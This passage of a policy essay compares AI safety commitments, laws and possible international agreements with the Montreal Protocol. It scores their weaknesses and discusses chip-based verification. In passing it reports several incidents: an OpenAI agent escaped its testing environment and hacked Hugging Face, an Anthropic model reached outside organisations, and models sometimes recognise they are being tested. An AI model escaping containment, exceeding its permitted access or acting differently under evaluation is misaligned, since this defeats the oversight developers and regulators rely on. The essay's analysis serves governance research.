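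All four layers of the accord concern whether a company's own controls work as intended, and none limits what a company may build or how fast. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord deals with a real part of the danger of carelessness inside one company, but it does not address the race. If the race is the main danger, the signatories promise more than the accord can deliver when they call their controls "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone".

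### What companies have delivered

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether AI companies have kept their safety commitments. It uses a rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score what all 16 signatories had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent.

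Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 disclosed nothing and scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. Most companies disclosed nothing even though a thief who stole the weights could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Companies have a reason to keep some security measures secret, but they made their promise in public, and an outsider cannot distinguish secret compliance from noncompliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies volunteer verifiable evidence of how they meet each commitment. The scores also do not show what the commitments changed, because a company earns the same credit for a practice it started in 2022 as for one it adopted because of its promise.

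Delivery on the Seoul commitments was also partial. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted published safety policies from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed. Publishing a policy was the easiest part of the promise, since it required only a document.

In a broader rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025, outside experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the rest a D or slightly lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for strict limits on such systems, so its choice of questions probably reflects that view. Still, its ranking shows that companies can make similarly worded promises and behave quite differently, much as the United States and the Soviet Union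 did under the same treaty.

### Which AI promises are costly signals?

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies signalling theory to AI. It uses the four mechanisms that Quek tested, including instalment costs, which a party incurs over time. The middle column gives examples from the paper, and the last column applies each mechanism to AI developers.

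| Mechanism | Example in the paper | Possible example from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public commitments to test models | A promise to pause training at a threshold |
| Sunk costs | Building large test facilities | Holding back a finished model |
| Instalment costs | Lasting verification of AI systems, or accounting for chips in data centres | Regular audits by outsiders |
| Reducible costs | Research on models that people can interpret | Safety work that later makes a product more reliable |

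In March 2023, OpenAI published a long "system card" about the risks of its GPT-4 model. Imbrie and colleagues treat this as a signal of concern for safety, but think OpenAI's earlier release of ChatGPT drowned it out by encouraging other companies to hurry. They contrast this with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT was on the market. Anthropic gave up early customers by waiting, which an insincere company would have been less willing to do.

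The comparison has weaknesses. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly objected to its treatment of the company. A young company might also have held back a product for commercial reasons, such as a lack of computing power. Restraint also sends no signal if nobody outside the company knows about it at the time.

The scheme is most useful for asking what freedom a company could regain after making a commitment. A public promise constrains a company only as long as the company cannot easily back out of it. A company that writes, interprets and amends its own safety framework can back out whenever it is willing to accept some criticism.

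### When promises became expensive

In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in Perrigo's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors pressed ahead. The company also argued that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

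Anthropic replaced the old rule with promises of regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals and, in some cases, outside review. It would still consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new promise is much harder to break because Anthropic itself decides whether those two conditions are met.

The calculation about six developers supports part of Kaplan's argument. One company's pause removes only a fraction of the risk, and might remove none if less careful rivals take its place. But the race already existed in 2023, when Anthropic was earning credit for the promise. The argument also doesn't justify dropping a conditional promise to stop if the company's main rivals verifiably stopped too.

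The case resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, except that no successor was involved. As the threshold came closer, keeping the promise no longer looked like the best choice to the same leaders who had made it. This weakens the hope that short time scales will make AI promises more reliable than climate promises. Even a burden share of 100 percent does little to make a promise reliable if the people who made it can cancel the burden before it arrives.

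When the policy changed, Chris Painter of METR warned that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Criticism grew over the year, and in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision. Such criticism is the only penalty for abandoning the promise, and the statement came nine months after the change. Anthropic did at least change its policy in public. A company that kept the old text and quietly ignored it would have scored better if judged only by its written policy.

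OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026, by contrast, is evidence of genuine commitment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Rugaber and colleagues report that it also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

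Eleven days without frontier training is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, and far more than signing an accord requires. It is less clear whether the pause shows genuine commitment, because a company that cared only about its own interests would also want to stop and repair a system that had escaped its limits, since another escape could bring lawsuits and regulation. In the earlier model's terms, *i* may not have been much larger than *s*.

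The changes that OpenAI kept after the pause are better evidence. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its staff must review a model before it moves from research to wider use. These measures slow the work every day, not only in the week after an incident. But OpenAI can still reverse them, and the pause does not show what the company would do if the danger were serious but no embarrassing incident had occurred.

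### What METR's review could change

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less credit than Anthropic did to the company's safeguards and training.

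That disagreement matters more than the shared conclusion. The finding may hold for the next model if good safeguards keep the risk low, but it will stop being true as models improve if the risk is low because of their limited ability. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's review is strong on the earlier of the five parts of a review but weak on the later ones. It assesses a named company, Anthropic, and METR saw examples left out of the public version that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested. METR also reached its own verdict, which Anthropic could not veto. But Anthropic supplied the evidence, the standard was the company's own claim, and METR cannot delay a model or require better monitoring.

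The unpublished examples also affect how much to trust outside ratings. The rubric that Wang and colleagues used may underrate companies that keep good practices secret, but METR's experience shows that public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Access to private evidence is therefore one of the most valuable things the 2026 accord could provide. The accord's auditors may be less free to use that evidence than METR was, because each company will choose its own auditor and could choose a more agreeable one next time.

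A review without penalties can still give investors, insurers, employees and legislators information they can act on. The review will have changed Anthropic's behaviour if its next risk report corrects the faults METR found, or if the company holds back a model until it has corrected them. If the next review finds the same faults, the process will look more like the nuclear treaty's disarmament reviews.

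### The case for flexible promises

Companies and many officials think voluntary promises suit a field that changes every few months. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that people interviewed by Transformer called the 2023 commitments a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. The White House also described them as a bridge to government action in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The 2026 signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" their steps later.

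Part of this argument is strong. A rule written in 2023 that named particular tests would be of little use now, because current models pass many of those tests easily. Researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the most serious risks, and a company that must follow an outdated procedure may have less time for a better one. Several governments have also turned parts of companies' safety frameworks into legal duties.

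But the speed of the field justifies flexible methods better than flexible duties. A company can promise that an outsider will test every major model before release, while leaving the choice of tests open. Speed also doesn't explain why 11 companies disclosed nothing about how they protect their model weights. And it is a reason to avoid slow reviews, because if a company promises audits without a completion date, it could release several generations of models before anyone reports.

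Governments mainly used the Montreal Protocol's flexibility to tighten its limits, whereas an AI company can loosen its framework overnight without anyone else's agreement. Companies could keep most of the flexibility they need if stricter rules applied at once and looser ones took effect only after public notice and a published opinion from an outsider. A sincere company would lose little by this, because it expects to loosen its rules rarely and for reasons it can defend.

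## Do AI laws and international AI agreements pass the test?

If enforced, AI laws start with an advantage over corporate promises, because a company can rewrite its own safety framework but cannot change a law without the legislature. The main international texts on AI lack this advantage, because each government largely decides for itself what they require.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

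The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any American law in regulating general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Since August 2025, developers releasing new models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, "assess and mitigate" the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

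For the first year, nobody could punish a breach. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to them. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. The requests went to more than 30 companies, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports. The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had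 gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

These incidents also exposed gaps. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers them, because it applies to companies that put models on the EU market, and a model that escapes during a test may not be on the market yet. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

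In September a European Commission spokesman said that the EU AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The claim of full enforcement was premature, because the Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply and the reported steps against model developers were questions, not fines or restrictions.

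### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. Companies that supply AI systems for these uses must manage the systems' risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules and some smaller ones through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

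| Rule | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| National schemes for testing AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |

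The official reason is that technical standards were late. Standards turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps an engineer can follow, and a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

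This reason fits the length of the delay. Under the original plan, companies would have had about 15 months between getting the standards and having to meet the duties. To have the same time before the new date of December 2027, they would have needed the standards by September 2026. The new date is therefore already tight. It also falls before the 2029 European elections, so most of the politicians who chose it should still be in office.

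But the missing standards did not force the EU to postpone. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on time, with a code of practice as a guide, although the Commission has not requested standards for those models. The EU could have tried the same for high-risk systems, though it would have been harder because far more companies, many of them small, supply or use them. Governments also caused part of the delay they cite. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had named a national contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025.

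Other changes have little to do with standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrows the definition of a "safety component", which permanently takes some systems out of the high-risk category. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they only have to take measures that support such understanding. The delay can also have lasting effects, because systems already on sale when the rules start are mostly exempt until their suppliers significantly change the design. Companies have 16 more months to sell systems on those terms.

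The evidence points to an honest delay with some weakening of the law. The Omnibus also tightened the law in one respect, by banning AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gained time. This suggests that the main duties remain, since a critic of overregulation would have less to complain about if they had disappeared.

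Legislators also rejected a proposal that would have made further delay easier. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that standards were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. A second postponement would therefore need another law. If the EU passed one after the standards were ready, retreat would be a better explanation than a lack of standards.

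### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

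This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty without changing what the company promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The dispute shows how a company can benefit from its own vague wording, even when it has a legal duty to follow it.

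No outside auditor checks compliance with California's SB 53. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in within an hour. The European maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would equal 11 days of that company's revenue. From 2027, a California state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

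New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, creates a state office to oversee the developers, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The tougher version that legislators passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, and it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower fines and the removal of that ban.

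The removed ban mattered more than the fines. Without it, a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it can comply with either state's law, so the laws are useful for transparency but much less useful for limiting danger. The federal government may also challenge them, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

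### The Council of Europe convention and the Paris Call

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first signatories. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council members, have ratified it. Parties must then take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government may either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures".

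Each party to the convention reports on its own performance to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it cannot penalise anyone. An amendment needs every party's acceptance. National courts could still give the convention some force, as Dutch and German courts did with climate promises.

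The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is not a treaty. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026, and six governments and ten companies signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

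The firmest promise in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is that developers will put in place ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never allowed outside testing could argue that its existing practice is to refuse.

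The signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating models, but give no date. They only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing warnings about incidents. The text has no penalties or review. The Dutch and French governments' published versions include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out.

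### The scores

The table uses the same scale as before. An asterisk means the provision is too new to judge in practice, so its score is based on the text alone. Laws have no voluntary signatories, so their score in the fourth column depends on whether legislators risked anything of their own, such as losing local industry.

| Instrument | Postponed burdens | Vague targets | Missing verification or enforcement | Costless signals | Reviews that never bind | Warnings |
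|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | No | Partly | No* | Partly | No* | 1 |
| EU, high-risk uses | Partly | Partly | Partly* | No | Partly* | 2 |
| California, SB 53 | No | Partly | Partly* | Partly | Partly* | 2 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Partly | Partly* | Partly | Partly* | 2 |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | 4 |
| Paris Call | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |

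The EU's rules for general-purpose models only partly meet the test of risking its own interests, because most of the leading developers are American. Its rules for high-risk systems directly burden European employers and banks, which may help explain why legislators postponed those rules but not the ones for general-purpose models.

All four statutory schemes have fewer warnings than the White House accord, which had 3.5. But eight of their scores depend on untested provisions or on rules that do not yet apply. If the AI Office never goes beyond asking questions, its rules for general-purpose models would have two or three warnings instead of one. The indicators also do not measure how much an instrument requires, as Kyoto's fairly low score showed. The two American laws mainly require a company to do whatever it wrote in its own framework.

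The Paris Call is only weeks old and scores about as badly as the Vienna Convention did, so its score alone is not enough reason to dismiss it. But unlike the Vienna negotiators, the Paris signatories set no date for concluding a protocol. Several of them had also already joined the Seoul commitments of 2024, so it is hard to treat the Paris Call as a first step.

### Do national security exemptions empty an agreement?

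The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

These exclusions cover a large part of the danger. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council about the use of AI to select targets and control nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A human rights convention that exempts intelligence agencies also leaves out some of the most powerful users of surveillance. Under the convention, exempt activities must still respect international human rights law, but that law already bound the governments concerned.

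Defenders can reply that governments would not have signed without the exemption, and that rules for civilian AI are worth having anyway. This is a good argument for the EU's Act. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and armies still has to meet its duties as a developer, and a court can check whether a system is used "exclusively" for exempt purposes. The argument is weaker for the convention, because governments are its main subjects and each decides what its own security requires.

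The Montreal Protocol also had exemptions, but a government that wanted one for a "critical use" had to apply to the other parties, which approved a stated quantity for a limited time. A similar procedure for military AI would require governments to reveal far more sensitive information than data on strawberry farming. A more realistic minimum would be a published list of exempt categories and a specific ban on the worst uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons. An agreement that exempts security is open to the charge of being a shadow solution if it claims to protect humanity from AI, but not if it claims only to regulate civilian products.

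### Which of Montreal's features exist for AI?

Several features that helped the ozone treaty have a rough counterpart in AI, but they are not yet connected to one another.

| Montreal feature | Counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable controlled item | Calculations used in training | The same number buys more ability each year |
| Few producers | Makers of advanced chips | Developers already hold millions of chips |
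| Trade limits that reward joining | Export controls on chips | Adopting safety rules does not lift them |
| Standing expert panels | A UN scientific panel | No vote on tighter limits follows its reports |
| Payments to latecomers | Proposed funds and shared computing power | They would expand use of the controlled item |
| Substitutes | Narrower or weaker models | They do not provide the same benefits |

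Computing power is the most promising of these. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips nearly four months, at a typical training speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second per chip. A developer can hardly do a training run that large by accident, and the run leaves records.

But unlike a tonne of CFCs, a calculation does not cause a fixed amount of harm. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the EU's lower threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds to cover the same abilities, and each reduction would make the rules apply to more developers.

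Chip production is at least as concentrated as CFC production was. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. Chinese companies make AI chips without those machines, though less efficiently.

Governments already use this concentration, but for a different purpose. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, mainly to protect its military and technological lead. The Montreal Protocol let countries outside it avoid the trade ban by obeying the same limits as members. The chip controls offer China no such option, so they give it a reason to build its own chip industry rather than accept safety rules. allAfrica (2026) reports that Macron has argued for something closer to Montreal, with agreement to the Paris Call's principles as a condition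 for market access, but so far this is only a suggestion.

The expert panels' reports also have no binding consequences. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report in July 2026, warning that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). If the ozone panels gave a similar warning, the parties could vote for limits that bound them all. No government has agreed to let others tighten its AI rules in this way.

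Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity, and participants at a summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Montreal fund paid poorer countries to give up CFCs, whereas these schemes would give them more AI. The schemes could still support an agreement if countries had to follow its safety rules to get access.

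### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could already verify some simple facts about large AI projects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten methods. A government can use some of them, including satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence and energy measurements, without its rival's help. A site with 100,000 advanced chips uses as much electricity as a small city, which is difficult to hide, but a site with 1,000 chips uses only about as much as a large office building.

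Other methods need access to data centres, chip factories or developers, or special features in the chips. Location checks are among the simplest of these, and Nvidia announced optional software for them in December 2025. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, allowing for the round trip. Someone trying to fake the chip's location could delay the answer but not speed it up.

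Finding out what a chip has been doing is much harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the models they train. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots matched a permitted training run. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and each of those held incriminating evidence, inspectors who examined 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

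1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, but they need a complete list of them, because they can't find a secret data centre by sampling only declared chips. This makes it important to track new chips from the factory, which gets harder the longer governments wait.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. The devices would also have to protect trade and military secrets, or governments would refuse to install them.

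An agreement requiring countries to declare large data centres and allow visits could therefore start soon, but one limiting what developers may train could not yet rely on proof of compliance. Neither would establish that a permitted model was safe, since current tests can miss dangerous abilities and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Detection is fairly likely for enormous projects but unlikely for small or hidden ones, so under the earlier model of cheating, any penalties would have to be large.

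### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that no ready substitute provides AI's benefits. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which chemical cooled it. With AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that can find software flaws for the owner to repair can also find them for an attacker to exploit.

Partial substitutes exist. A narrow model can predict protein shapes without being able to write computer viruses, and developers can leave some dangerous material out of the training data. But a protein model will not satisfy customers who want a general assistant. An AI company that agrees to stop at a limit has nothing to sell comparable to the CFC replacements DuPont could expect to earn money from.

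Governments' incentives also differ. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. But a country that limits its own AI may lose military and economic power while remaining exposed to models from abroad. No one has produced an estimate of AI's risks that governments accept as they came to accept measurements of the ozone hole.

AI violations are also harder to detect and reverse than CFC violations. Scientists caught the illegal CFC-11 producers by sampling the air, but no similar measurement can detect a secret model. The ozone layer slowly recovers once factories stop making CFCs, whereas cutting off the supply of chips will not remove copies of a model that someone has stolen and published.

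### What a global framework would need

At the end of the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to start talks on a global framework for managing AI risks and develop it within a year. He wants shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack expertise. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

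The proposal is an invitation to negotiate, so scoring it would be premature. Its emphasis on independent evaluation is promising, but it does not yet contain a number, a duty-holder or a penalty. To avoid all five warnings, a framework would need roughly the following:

- Early burdens: governments declare their large data centres within months, and stricter duties follow on fixed dates.
- Precise duties: the text names who must act and sets a computing threshold, with a rule for lowering it as training becomes more efficient.
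- Checks and penalties: inspectors can visit without waiting for an invitation, and countries that cheat lose access to chips.
- A demanding entry requirement: a country joins by opening its first sites to inspection, not just by signing.
- A binding review: after each expert assessment, a qualified majority can tighten the limits for every member.

No major AI power has shown that it would accept terms like these, and a framework that all countries could sign next year would probably contain few of them. A more plausible start would be a short agreement on declarations and incident reports, with a mandate to negotiate limits by a set date, like the one ozone negotiators adopted in 1985.

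The agreement would not need every country at first. The Montreal Protocol took effect once countries with two-thirds of the consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. For AI, a threshold of two-thirds of computing power would be too low, because the agreement could start without China. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. On those figures, the threshold would have to be above 85 percent to require both countries.
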